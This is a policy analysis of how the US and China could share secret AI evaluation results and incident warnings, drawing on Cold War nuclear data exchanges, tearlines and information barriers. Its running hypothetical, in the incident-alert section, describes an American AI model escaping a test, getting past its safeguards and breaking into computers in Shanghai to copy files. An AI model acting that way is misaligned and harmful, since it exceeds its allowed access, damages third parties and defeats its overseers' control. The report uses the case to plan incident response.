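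The law firm WilmerHale reports in *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) that a central Communist Party group decides what is secret, who may disclose it and under what circumstances, and that this group answers in practice to the Politburo Standing Committee, China's top leadership. The law's wording is less specific. It assigns the central body to lead secrecy work and coordinate "major matters". A disclosure to Washington about advanced AI would surely count as a major matter, so WilmerHale's reading is plausible for this case even if lower officials handle ordinary disclosures.

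The revised law also mentions "work secrets", which are facts that an organization produces or obtains in its official work and that aren't state secrets but would have some adverse effect if released. They resemble controlled unclassified information in the United States. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the rules on work secrets mainly bind government bodies and their staff. If so, a Chinese agency might have to withhold its report on a private model while the developer could still discuss the model, much as in the American example of the score of 37.

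In China, companies need a secrecy qualification to develop or produce weapons, build classified computer systems or do certain other secret work. The qualification is roughly equivalent to an American facility clearance. According to China's State Council, a company must normally have existed in China for at least a year, had no leaks in the past year and assigned only Chinese citizens to the secret work. It can't pass that work on to another company. Employees who handle state secrets need permission to leave the country.

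### What is known about Chinese AI companies

The law specifies which kinds of work require a qualification, but not which AI developers have one or how much of their research officials treat as secret. Recent reports about the companies rely mostly on unnamed sources. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities discussed limits on foreign access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The authorities also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. These were only discussions when the article appeared in July.

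In September, InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) summarized a Bloomberg report that since the start of the year Beijing had restricted foreign trips by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The spouses and children of some executives now needed permission to travel too. These restrictions resemble the rule for employees who handle state secrets, but it is unclear whether officials relied on it.

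Both reports suggest that Beijing treats private AI work as a strategic asset, but neither shows that it has classified any company's model or test results. China may have fewer formal secrets about commercial AI than the United States does, or it may have more and hide them better.

### Exchanging secrets in both directions

An exchange is harder to arrange when both sides have such rules. American negotiators need approval before they offer a military secret, and Chinese negotiators need approval from a body that the Americans may not be able to identify. Both delegations could arrive willing to trade information but without the approval to offer any first. If China then declined to discuss a model, the Americans couldn't easily tell whether it was hiding a danger or still waiting for approval.

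The American rule about equal benefit requires officials to judge whether China's information is worth at least as much as their own, which is difficult because they usually have not seen it yet. Test scores would be easier to value if the two sides first described their tests in unclassified terms.

Exchanging information would also create new secrets. The United States must protect a foreign government's information at least as well as that government requires, and DoD forbids passing a foreign government's classified information to another foreign government without the first one's written consent. DoD therefore couldn't forward a secret Chinese incident report to Britain unless China agreed. China's law also covers matters that China has promised other governments to keep secret, so an American score given in confidence could become a Chinese state secret. If China reported an accident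 involving an American company's model, the company's engineers might need security clearances to learn what went wrong.

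## What the United States and Russia disclosed to each other about secret weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, exchanged information about their nuclear forces for decades despite strict secrecy rules on both sides. The exchanges worked best for the numbers and locations of missiles, which each side could partly check with its own satellites, and much less well for warheads, because neither side wanted to reveal how its weapons worked. Most of the successful exchanges were made under a treaty or a leader's direct decision rather than under the ordinary disclosure rules written for allies.

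### Satellites in the SALT negotiations

The United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in Helsinki in November 1969 to limit their long-range missiles and missile defenses. The Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors on its territory, so each side would have to check the other from outside, mainly with spy satellites that neither government discussed in public.

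American satellites had photographed the Soviet Union since August 1960. By 1968, analysts trusted the pictures enough to state flatly that the Soviets had started no new intercontinental missile complexes in the past year. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* describes how negotiators relied on satellites without mentioning them, writing instead of "national technical means of verification", which covered satellites, ground stations and other intelligence equipment. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972, each side agreed to use these means to check compliance, not to interfere with the other side's, and not to deliberately conceal things from them.

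Neither government had to declassify anything to sign the treaty. Each knew that the other had satellites, so the phrase gave away nothing, but it left some doubt about what the treaty protected. American officials had planned to add a statement that current practices could continue, and the Soviet delegation had agreed to stay silent about it. In February 1972 the Soviets said they would instead answer that the treaty's text was adequate. An officer at the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the American satellites, noted speculation that without such a statement Moscow could later challenge the satellites.

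In 1969, NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, had proposed a different solution, an openly acknowledged satellite system used only to verify treaties. Officials could have used its pictures to challenge a violation, even one that a spy satellite had spotted first, without exposing the secret program. The government rejected the idea, so it had to ask Congress and the public to trust a treaty without describing the main means of verifying it.

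The talks also produced a small but useful disclosure about the SA-5, a Soviet antiaircraft missile. Some American defense experts feared that the Soviets could upgrade it to shoot down ballistic missiles. Soviet negotiators had long avoided the subject, but in June 1970 a Soviet official told the Americans that an upgrade would mean replacing almost every component. The CIA had been giving American officials the same assessment for years, and Sayre Stevens, a CIA analyst who was there, thought the admission largely settled the argument. The Americans would have had little reason to trust the statement if it had not agreed with evidence they had collected themselves.

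### Admitting that the satellites existed

President Kennedy had made the satellite program secret early in his term. The Soviets had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, and he feared that they would attack satellites too if the United States admitted to spying from space. That danger faded once the Soviets had their own reconnaissance satellites. By the 1970s, anyone who followed the subject knew about the satellites, but officials still could not mention them.

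*Declassifying the "Fact of" Satellite Reconnaissance* (Richelson, 2007) traces the long argument within the US government over whether to admit that it used reconnaissance satellites. In June 1972, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird urged the White House to acknowledge the satellites to make its claims about verification credible. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, decided against it. Two years later William Colby, the director of central intelligence, complained that officials who were asked about verification had to either break security rules or look evasive. James Schlesinger, by then defense secretary, replied that the government had little to gain from declassification and much to lose.

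President Carter faced the same public doubts when he negotiated a second treaty, SALT II. In May 1978 he lowered the classification of the satellites' existence from secret to confidential. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and the head of the arms control agency, Paul Warnke, pressed him to go further. A committee of the National Security Council agreed on September 20, and Carter approved its recommendation the next day, completing a decision that had taken the government six years. He announced the satellites' existence in a speech at the Kennedy Space Center on October 1. In the ten days before the speech, officials planned how to notify the Soviet Union, allies and Congress, and drafted answers to 31 questions they expected from reporters.

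Carter declassified very little. He confirmed in a speech that the United States used photographic satellites to monitor arms agreements, but the government did not release the pictures or describe what the cameras could see. Three days before the speech, the National Reconnaissance Office's *Declassification of "Fact Of" Photographic Satellite Reconnaissance* (1978) reminded staff that no other security rule had changed and that they still could not admit the office existed. The government did not acknowledge its signals intelligence satellites, which intercept radio transmissions, until 1996.

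The State Department found that the harm some officials had predicted did not occur. But the announcement also did less good than its supporters had hoped. According to Richelson's summary of the CIA's *Reactions to the President's Acknowledgment of the Fact of Satellite Photoreconnaissance* (1978), the agency had correctly predicted that the disclosure would not relieve public concern about SALT. Moscow learned almost nothing, because it already knew the fact that secrecy had mainly kept from American voters. This is therefore a better example of cautious officials overestimating a risk than of one state reassuring another.

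### Soviet numbers in SALT II

In the first round of SALT, the Soviets avoided giving figures for their forces, and the negotiators worked largely from American figures. Soviet secrecy also kept information from Soviet diplomats. In a discussion published by the National Security Archive, a research group, a former Soviet official recalls that during the Carter years nobody taught the Foreign Ministry about military matters. He learned by asking individual officers, who told him not to reveal that they had helped.

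SALT II required more openness because the two sides agreed to sign a common set of numbers. When Soviet chief negotiator Vladimir Semenov handed over his side's data, he reportedly said that doing so overturned 400 years of Russian history. The memorandum the two sides signed in Vienna on June 18, 1979, listed 1,398 Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles, 950 for submarine missiles, and 156 heavy bombers. The American figures were 1,054, 656 and 574.

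American intelligence already had good estimates of the Soviet totals. The agreed figures were still useful because the two governments had to settle what counted as a launcher or a heavy bomber before signing. If American satellites later found an extra missile silo, American officials could compare the new total with a number the Soviets had accepted. They could not have used their own secret estimate this way without revealing it.

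The memorandum called for new figures when the treaty took effect. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote. The treaty never took effect, and the scheduled update never took place. The two governments later said they would respect the treaty's limits anyway, which shows that a promise to limit weapons can continue without the exchange of data that would help each side check it.

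### What New START revealed, and to whom

The two countries exchanged the most information under New START, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in 2010. The treaty took effect in February 2011 and limited each country to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

The two governments exchanged a full set of data at the start and promised to update it every six months. They also sent each other notifications between updates. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, explains the purpose of these notifications. For example, if one side removed a missile from its silo for maintenance, it would notify the other within five days. Each side gave 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left its factory, so that the other could watch for it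 with satellites. The *Analysis* also describes the unique identifiers on missiles and bombers that let inspectors tell them apart.

Inspectors visited bases to check the data. In one type of inspection, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile at the base carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and looked at the objects on its front end. If the hosts had described an object as a decoy, the inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that it was not nuclear. This let them test the declaration without looking inside a warhead.

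The United States and Russia each carried out 18 inspections under New START in 2011, the yearly maximum, and by early 2012 they had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. *New START expires*, on the news site buzb.uz, gives totals of more than 300 inspections and 25,000 notifications over about ten years.

Some of this information reached Russia but not the American public:

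| Information | Given to the other government | Rules for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Total warheads, missiles, bombers and launchers | Yes | Either government could publish both countries' totals |
| Number of warheads at each missile or submarine base | Yes | Each could publish its own figures but needed agreement to publish the other's |
| Coordinates, unique identifiers and site diagrams | Yes | Neither could publish them unless both agreed |
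| Internal design of warheads | No | Secret |

During the first New START data exchange in 2011, an American official told Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) that "all exchanges are classified and will not be subject to release". Kristensen points out in *New START Data Exchange* that the public had known more under the earlier START treaty, when anyone who asked could get a detailed American document listing both countries' forces by weapon and facility. Under New START, however, the Russians learned how many warheads were actually on the missiles, which START had only estimated with a counting rule.

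The US government could reasonably keep site diagrams from the public, since they might help a terrorist or a thief. It had a weaker case for hiding the number of missiles at an American base when the country with the most reason to target that base already had the figure. The treaty let each government publish this kind of information about its own forces, so the United States withheld it by its own choice. Still, the arrangement shows that the United States can send classified military information to a rival on a regular schedule for more than a decade.

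The two sides also shared some telemetry, the radio signals a missile sends about its performance during a test flight. Telemetry reveals a lot about what a missile can do, so they were more careful with it. New START provided for each side to share data on the same number of launches, up to five a year. Under the earlier treaty, only the country that supplied a recording could release it to the public, unless the two agreed otherwise, according to the U.S. State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*.

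### The end of the exchange

President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and Russia stopped sending data and notifications at the end of that month. Fortune (2023) reported that American officials offered to continue the twice-yearly data exchange and stopped only when Moscow refused to send its own data. In June the United States began withholding notifications too. The U.S. State Department (2023) called these steps reversible and promised to drop them if Russia complied again.

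The suspension shows unusually clearly what the disclosures had added to American intelligence. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) states with high confidence that Russia did not exceed the treaty's limits on a large scale in 2024. But it says Russia was probably close to the limit of 1,550 warheads for much of the year and may have gone slightly over it. Satellites could reveal a major buildup but could not count the warheads under a missile's nose cone. Officials also acknowledged that the missing data and inspections would not have removed all their uncertainty.

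Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) that the inspections also helped American intelligence and the Russians understand each other's forces. Governments accept this when they expect to learn about as much as they reveal. They find it harder to accept if one side is far more secretive, because that side's inspectors learn things they could have read in newspapers.

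The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Negotiators had discussed continuing to observe its limits after that date, but FAS's *The Aftermath* notes that neither president had approved such a plan and that it was unclear whether the plan would include verification. Trump called for a new and better treaty the same day. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations that month on a new treaty.

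### Warhead secrets in the 1990s

New START counted the warheads on deployed missiles but not those in storage. The two countries had tried to exchange much more information in the 1990s, when relations were better than at any time since the Second World War. In September 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to share detailed information about their total stocks of warheads and of the plutonium and uranium used to make them. Much of this information was secret under nuclear law, so sharing it required a formal agreement for cooperation, which Congress first permitted that year.

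American officials gave Russia a draft agreement in 1995, but Russia broke off the talks before the end of the year, and the two sides never finished it. Russian officials gave no full public explanation. The draft asked for a lot of detail, and the Russian security services may have thought it went too far. The United States had already found a way around its own legal obstacle, so that obstacle did not decide the outcome. In 2010 the Obama administration published the size of the American stockpile, 5,113 warheads, without getting a Russian figure in return, although the United States had earlier hoped to trade this information.

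The Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which the two governments also agreed to in December 1994, succeeded partly because it covered only unclassified information. Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together on storing and monitoring nuclear material, preventing accidents and theft, and checking that a country had dismantled a warhead. They could discuss methods in general terms without describing a particular weapon. Nobody had to approve the release of secrets for each meeting, and the program lasted until 2005.

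Scientists working only with unclassified information could design a method for checking a warhead and try it on a harmless object, but they could not show each other that it worked on a real warhead. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) started the Trilateral Initiative in 1996 to try to solve this problem, so that IAEA inspectors could confirm that plutonium from dismantled weapons had gone into monitored storage. An ordinary radiation measurement of a weapon part would have revealed too much, because its details can show the plutonium's composition and help someone work out the weapon's design.

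The partners therefore developed information barriers. A detector measures the object inside a closed container, and a computer next to the detector compares the measurement with limits that the parties have already agreed. The equipment keeps the measurement to itself and shows the inspector only a green or red light for each question:

- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Is it the kind that weapons use, with little plutonium-240 compared with plutonium-239?
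- Is there more than an agreed minimum amount?

The weapon's owner needed to know that this machine could not leak the measurement, for instance through a hidden transmitter, while the inspector needed to know that the owner had not rigged it to show green every time. Each side wanted to open the machine and check it, but the owner could not let the inspector keep equipment that had measured a secret object. The inspector could still test the machine beforehand with unclassified plutonium of known composition, or choose one of several identical machines at random for the measurement and take another apart.

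The technical work went well. American scientists demonstrated an information barrier on a real weapon component at Los Alamos in 2000, with Russians watching. A Russian laboratory later built its own machine and showed it to American visitors in 2009. But the initiative had ended in 2002, and neither government had placed any weapons plutonium under the system. Secrecy made the problem expensive and slow to solve, but it doesn't explain why the governments failed to use the solution. Fading political interest was probably a bigger reason.

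### Help with nuclear locks

Governments have also shared safety technology to make accidents by a rival less likely. The best-known example is the permissive action link, a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting these locks to its weapons in the early 1960s. American officials wanted the Soviets to have locks too, because a Soviet officer who fired a weapon without permission would have endangered Americans as much as anyone.

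American officials shared the idea of the locks but not the design. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech in Michigan in December 1962. Once Soviet engineers knew that such a device was practical, they could develop their own, but they learned nothing that would help them defeat an American lock. American officials still made this distinction near the end of the Cold War. According to a record of talks published by the National Security Archive, they offered to discuss how each country prevented unauthorized launches but made clear that they did not propose to go into state secrets.

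Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares several such decisions in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argues that the complexity of the technology helps explain when states give or refuse help. A government can share a simple device by describing the principle. More advanced locks are built deep into a weapon, and much of what engineers would need to explain is not written down, so they would have to work closely together to transfer them. This requires trust between the two countries' scientists and carries a greater risk of revealing how the weapon works.

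The pattern fits the 1990s fairly well. American and Russian weapons scientists knew each other from earlier joint work, and the United States helped Russia protect warheads in storage and in transit. Some of that help required little access, such as the fencing and sensors that Russian forces could install at warhead storage sites without letting Americans in. But when China sought help with advanced locks in the same decade, the United States declined. It also withheld this technology from Pakistan after 2001, although it spent about $100 million on other nuclear security aid there. Pakistani officials were also wary because an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable the weapon.

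American and Chinese nuclear scientists had some contact in the 1990s, but much less history together than American and Russian scientists. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that the United States led in every field they worked on, while China had started late and was eager to learn. Such an unequal exchange is easy to attack at home. The laboratory visits stopped in 1999, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapons designs. The committee's wider claims were controversial, but American officials could hardly defend the visits at the time.

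Ding's argument does not prove that complexity caused each refusal. The United States also trusted China less after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, and had a much more urgent reason to help Russia, whose nuclear weapons were at risk as the Soviet state collapsed. These explanations are hard to separate with so few cases.

### What made disclosure possible

In most of the successful exchanges, each side could check what it was told. They used satellites to check the number of missiles and inspectors to check the warheads on a missile. A government that lied in its declaration risked an inspector choosing a missile that would expose the lie. The locks were an exception, but the Soviets could decide whether the idea was worth copying without believing anything the Americans told them about American weapons.

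Both sides also gave similar information, at least about their forces. This made disclosure easier to defend at home and gave each side something to lose by stopping. It also made the system fragile, since the United States responded to Russia's refusal by withholding data of its own. Sharing safety ideas depended less on an equal return, because the country giving help benefited if the other had fewer accidents.

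The exchanges seldom required a special decision. Once New START was in force, staff sent most notifications through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in each capital set up for such messages. The treaty specified what they could send, in which format and by what deadline. Presidents had to agree to this system, but they did not have to approve individual notifications, such as those about missiles going in for maintenance.

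Governments sometimes declassified the main fact, as Carter did with the satellites and the Obama administration did with the size of the stockpile. More often they shared secrets with each other under rules that restricted publication, discussed a problem without revealing secrets, or used equipment that kept them hidden. These cases suggest that classification makes disclosure to a rival slow and selective, but rarely impossible when leaders want it.

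### Why AI is a harder case

Missiles are easy to count because they are large and take years to build, and silos don't move. The other country could check a declaration of 1,398 launchers because satellites could find most of them. Satellite images can show an AI data center, and perhaps help estimate how much electricity it uses, but they can't show what the models inside can do. A developer can also copy a model in minutes or improve it by connecting it to better tools. The number of advanced chips a country has is probably the closest thing in AI to a missile count, but it indicates only how much training the country could do.

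Nuclear negotiators could also agree on units, although they had to invent some of them. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, even though it could carry many more and neither country normally kept any on board. A conventional warhead on a long-range missile still counted as a nuclear one. These rules were somewhat arbitrary, but both sides used the same ones. The United States and China have no agreed unit for a dangerous cyber ability, so neither could tell from the other's test scores whose model was more dangerous. Even an information barrier would not help until they agreed on what its green light should indicate.

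The weapons also belonged to governments, while most leading AI models belong to companies. An American president could disclose the number of warheads on a missile without asking its manufacturer. Private companies can still be inspected. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of shorter-range missiles, Soviet inspectors spent years monitoring the gates of a Utah missile plant run by a private company, Hercules. But Hercules was making missiles for the US government, which as the customer could largely decide whether to allow inspections. An AI developer has many other customers, and its trade secrets may be worth more to it than any government contract.

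AI is easier for rivals to examine in one respect, because outsiders can download and test some leading Chinese models, whereas the Soviets could not buy an American missile and take it apart. American companies also publish more about their models' failures than either superpower published about its warheads. A rival that wants to understand a released model may therefore need less disclosure from the other government than Moscow once did. Models that companies keep for internal use are more like the old weapons programs, except that satellites cannot count them.

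RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the history of nuclear locks to conclude that the United States may want its competitors to have safer AI, but technical help could also make their models more capable. RAND considers risk management procedures and incident reporting safer subjects for cooperation. With AI, a safety method is harder to separate from a general improvement than it was with nuclear locks, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army.

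New START set a modest precedent for incident reporting. If either country decided that its own actions might look ambiguous, such as moving missiles to a higher state of readiness, it had to take steps to prevent a misunderstanding, which could include explaining the actions in advance. This required no satellites or common unit of measurement. But the duty began only when the country itself recognized the ambiguity, and a government whose AI agents had broken into foreign computers might not find out until the other side was already investigating.

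## Summaries and other forms that might be shared

A government that won't give a rival a secret document can often share something based on it, such as a summary, a warning or a yes-or-no answer. Descriptions of test methods and short incident alerts are the most promising forms for the United States and China, because they can be useful without revealing a secret test score or task. Statements about danger thresholds are riskier than they look, because a rival can combine several of them to work out the threshold.

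### Three tests

A government can judge any form of disclosure by three tests:

1. Harm: could anyone use it to attack a network, steal a model or build a more dangerous one?
2. Information: does it tell the rival something new that the rival wants to know?
3. Credibility: does the rival have a reason to believe it?

These tests often conflict, because the details that would convince a rival tend to be the ones it could misuse. The table applies the tests to eight forms. The ratings are rough, since much depends on what is in the material shared.

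| Form | Harm | Information | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial declassification | Depends on the passages, which criminals can read too | Exact findings | Fair, because outside experts can dispute them |
| Sanitized summary | Low if the editing is careful | The main finding | Weak, because the evidence is missing |
| Intelligence tearline | Low if the editing is careful | The main finding, often sooner | Weak, because the source is missing |
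| Statement that a model is above or below a threshold | Low once, higher with repetition | Whether the government is worried | Weak for an unreleased model |
| Test methods without the questions | Low if they omit ways to draw out dangerous skills | How thorough the testing is | Fair, because the rival can try the methods |
| Incident alert | Moderate, because it may expose a weakness | That an intrusion may be an accident, and where to look | Fair, because the rival can check its own computers |
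| Joint unclassified benchmark | Low | Comparable scores on ordinary tasks | Good for released models |
| Cryptographic or hardware check | Low if the equipment is secure | Only the agreed result | Good if both sides trust the equipment |

### Excerpts, summaries and tearlines

In a partial declassification, officials release some passages of a secret document and black out the rest. Readers see the original wording, so they don't have to trust a paraphrase. But the government chooses which passages to release, so a rival that reads a reassuring one may suspect that the blacked-out passages contain bad news.

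A sanitized summary is a new text that leaves out sources, methods and sensitive details. Vaguer wording alone doesn't make a secret fact unclassified, so an official must still approve the summary's release.

American intelligence agencies routinely write such summaries, called tearlines. A tearline is the part of a secret report that gives its substance without identifying sources, methods or operational details. On a printed report, it sat below a line where the reader could tear the page. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, sets the policy in *Tearline Production and Dissemination*. The Federation of American Scientists (2012) quotes the policy's instruction to write tearlines "for the broadest possible readership" that the rules on protecting sources allow. A tearline may still be classified, though at a lower level than the full report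 or with fewer limits on who can read it. ODNI's *ICD 208*, a related directive, calls for guidance on describing sources at several levels of classification, which should save disclosure officers from inventing new wording for each request.

AI evaluators could do the same. An evaluator who has just finished a test knows which details are sensitive and could immediately write a three-sentence summary that leaves them out, so that nobody has to write one from the file during a crisis. Officials would still have to approve its release, but they could decide in hours instead of weeks.

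Tearlines mostly serve readers who already trust the agency, such as soldiers, police and allies. A Chinese official would want to know how the agency reached its conclusion, which a tearline leaves out. A tearline would work better for a warning that the Chinese side could investigate itself than for a claim that an American model is safe.

### Three versions of one test result

In the earlier invented example, a model solved 37 of an agency's 100 secret tasks, and the agency's secret threshold was 30. Suppose the agency also recorded how the model did on each kind of task. It could describe the result in at least three ways:

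- Detailed: "We tested Model X with its safeguards removed and gave it ten attempts at each of 100 tasks. It solved 37: 21 of the 30 that began with a stolen password, 14 of the 40 that required finding a software flaw, and 2 of the 30 on industrial control systems. We treat a score of 30 or more as a security risk."
- Medium: "We tested Model X with its safeguards removed on a large set of realistic network intrusions. It solved between a third and a half of them, and did best when it started with a stolen password."
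- Short: "We tested Model X and consider it a security risk."

| Version | About the model | About the tests | About the agency's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Its success rate at each kind of attack | Their number, mix and rules | The exact threshold, and which attacks the agency expects |
| Medium | Its rough ability and one strength | That they are realistic, and that some begin with a stolen password | That the agency can measure such attacks |
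| Short | That the agency thinks it is dangerous | That they exist | That the score is at or above the threshold |

A thief who read the detailed version would learn that the model is worth stealing for attacks that start with a stolen password, where it succeeded 70 percent of the time, but not for attacks on power plants, where it succeeded about 7 percent. The thief could also infer from the 30 tasks on industrial systems that the agency worries about those systems.

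The medium version reveals much less. "Between a third and a half" fits any score from 34 to 50, and the text includes no threshold. It could still help Chinese defenders, who might decide to spend more on protecting passwords. If Model X is on sale, Chinese evaluators can run a public hacking test on it to see whether the claim is plausible, although the public version's safeguards may lower its score.

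The short version is a poor compromise, although it looks safest. It tells the rival almost nothing about the model, because the agency hasn't explained what it means by a security risk, but it still reveals that the agency's secret threshold is no higher than this model's score.

### Finding a threshold with yes-or-no answers

One such statement does little damage, but a series of them can reveal the threshold exactly. Suppose a rival knows how several models scored on the 100 tasks and knows that the threshold is a whole number from 1 to 100. It learns from the agency whether each model counts as a security risk:

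| Model's score | Security risk? | Thresholds still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Yes | 1 to 50 |
| 25 | No | 26 to 50 |
| 37 | Yes | 26 to 37 |
| 31 | Yes | 26 to 31 |
| 28 | No | 29 to 31 |
| 30 | Yes | 29 or 30 |
| 29 | No | 30 |

Seven answers are enough because each one rules out about half of the remaining possibilities, so seven can distinguish among up to 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128, possibilities. Finding a threshold on a scale of 1,000 would take only three more.

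A real rival couldn't request models with convenient scores or see the agency's scores. It could run its own hacking test on every released model and look for the point on its own scale where the American verdict changes from "no" to "yes". That point would be about as useful as the number 30, because it would show which of the rival's own models the United States would consider dangerous. The estimate would be imprecise, since two tests rarely rank models in exactly the same order. Its precision would also depend on how many models had scores near the threshold. If 19 models had scores scattered at random across the scale, the nearest scores on either side of the threshold would be about 10 points apart on average.

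A developer is in a better position than a foreign government because, under the June 2026 executive order, it can ask whether a model it is still building meets the government's threshold. It could deliberately get answers about models near the threshold by submitting several slightly different versions of one model.

The agency can limit how often a developer asks, publish verdicts in batches months later, or change its tasks and threshold so that old answers no longer help anyone work out the current threshold. It could also stay silent about models near the threshold, but then its silence would show that a model was close. Giving an occasional false answer would hide the threshold better, but would also give rivals a good reason to disbelieve all the answers.

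### Sharing methods and building a joint benchmark

A description of test methods, such as which tools a model can use and who checks the results, avoids this problem because it contains no verdicts. Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, argues that the United States and China should start by discussing how to test models for extreme risks. It compares such tests to crash tests for cars, but notes that a model changes after release as developers update it and users discover new abilities. A good method therefore stays useful longer than a score, which can go out of date within months.

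A rival can try a method on its own models, so it can judge the method's quality without trusting the government that shared it. But it can't tell whether that government uses the method itself, so a description of the method doesn't show that the other country's models are safe.

Summaries can also do harm if they explain how to get the best performance out of a model. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", a simple instruction that greatly improved performance on many tasks. Evaluators use such techniques to find the upper limit of a model's abilities, but a rival's developers could use them to improve their own models. A government could share the number of attempts and the grading rules but leave out the prompts and software tools.

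The two countries could also write a benchmark together from unclassified material. This would give AI negotiators a common unit of measurement like the one missile negotiators had, which they currently lack. Each country could run the benchmark on the other's released models and compare its results with the official results.

Both countries' developers would have seen the questions, though, and could train their models on them, deliberately or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in about half of the 31 models it examined, and another that found that leaks inflate scores more in larger models. Each country could write half the questions and withhold them until the day of the test. Even then, an unclassified benchmark would leave out the attacks that worry governments most. It could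 show that two models are about equally good at ordinary hacking, but not whether either could break into a military command system.

### What the UK institute publishes

The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has used several of these forms. It is part of the British government's science department and tests models, some before release, for dangerous skills in hacking, chemistry and biology. It still publishes many of its findings.

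In May 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute reported on five leading models, replacing their names with colors. It had asked them more than 600 private questions about chemistry and biology, and found that several models had expert-level knowledge. The institute published this finding but not the questions or the names of the companies. This protected the developers but also prevented outsiders from checking the result for a given model.

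That December, the British institute and its American counterpart, now CAISI, published joint tests of OpenAI's o1 model, identifying it by name. The American side ran 40 public hacking challenges, of which o1 solved 45 percent and the best comparison model solved 35 percent. Anyone with access to o1 could repeat that test, so a Chinese laboratory could check the American government's claim about an American model without receiving anything privately from either government.

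The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) combined results from many models and reported that the share of apprentice-level hacking tasks that models could complete rose from about 10 percent in early 2024 to about 50 percent in 2025. This is close to the medium version of the invented result. Readers can't see the tasks, but they can interpret the percentage because "apprentice-level" describes the difficulty in human terms.

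The institute also gives away Inspect, its software for running tests. According to Bucknall and colleagues, an international network of safety institutes used Inspect and Moonshot, a similar Singaporean system, in a pilot testing exercise. Sharing the software reveals how evaluators organize a test, but not the secret questions they put into it.

The British reports are good evidence that a government body can work on national security risks and publish scores, trends and tools. They are weaker evidence that the NSA could do the same, because its tasks may draw on secret weaknesses in real networks. The public also can't tell which results the institute held back, so the published ones may be the least troubling.

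### What an incident alert needs to contain

An incident alert has to be fast. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that organizations put speed and usefulness ahead of completeness when they share information about AI incidents. It also recommends deciding in advance which events are in scope, including near misses, and setting enforceable rules on who may see the information and what they may use it for.

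In the earlier example of an American model that escapes from a test and breaks into computers in Shanghai, a minimal alert could have seven fields:

| Field | Example | Could it be classified? |
|---|---|---|
| Time and status | Began at 02:10; still under way | Rarely |
| Affected systems | A list of network addresses in Shanghai | Yes, if the list came from surveillance |
| Observed behavior | Copying files; no sign of deletion | Yes, if an intelligence agency saw it |
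| Explanation | Escaped from a company's test; no government ordered it | Rarely |
| Action so far | The developer will cut the model off by 03:30 | Rarely |
| Advice | Block these addresses and install this update | Yes, if the software flaw is secret |
| Contact | A named duty officer; next update at 04:00 | No |

The alert leaves out the model's name, how the American side discovered the problem and how the model got past its safeguards. The developer may regard some of that as a trade secret, and the Chinese side doesn't need it in the first hour. A fuller report could follow.

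Officials could quickly send only the fields that are rarely classified, but without the addresses the Chinese side might not find the intrusion. A standing presidential order could let officials send the addresses regardless of the list's source, but some alerts would then reveal what American surveillance can detect inside Chinese networks.

A government that had launched an attack could send the same text. China could check two claims in the example, that the intrusion is at the listed addresses and that it stops by 03:30. But an attacker could also stop on time after taking what it wanted, so the alert would lower suspicion without removing it. The alert would be most convincing if it arrived before Chinese engineers had noticed the intrusion, because an attacker would have little reason to reveal an undetected break-in.

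The staff who send and receive alerts would need practice. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries partly on whether they have joined international exercises involving AI since 2024 and whether their computer emergency teams belong to networks such as FIRST, a worldwide association of these teams. In an exercise, the two sides could discover that they interpret "still under way" differently, which would be dangerous to find out during a real incident.

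### When the US-China channel would be used

Neither government has published a threshold for using the incident channel they agreed to create in September, and public descriptions of it are broad. According to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), the Treasury secretary first proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that in November he spoke of rapid warnings about serious incidents, but he has not publicly defined "serious".

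It is also unclear which models count as a country's own. Bessent said either government could warn the other about an incident involving "its" models. That plainly covers an American company's test that goes wrong. It is less clear whether China would have to report an attack by a criminal in a third country who had downloaded a Chinese model, and Beijing might not know about such an attack.

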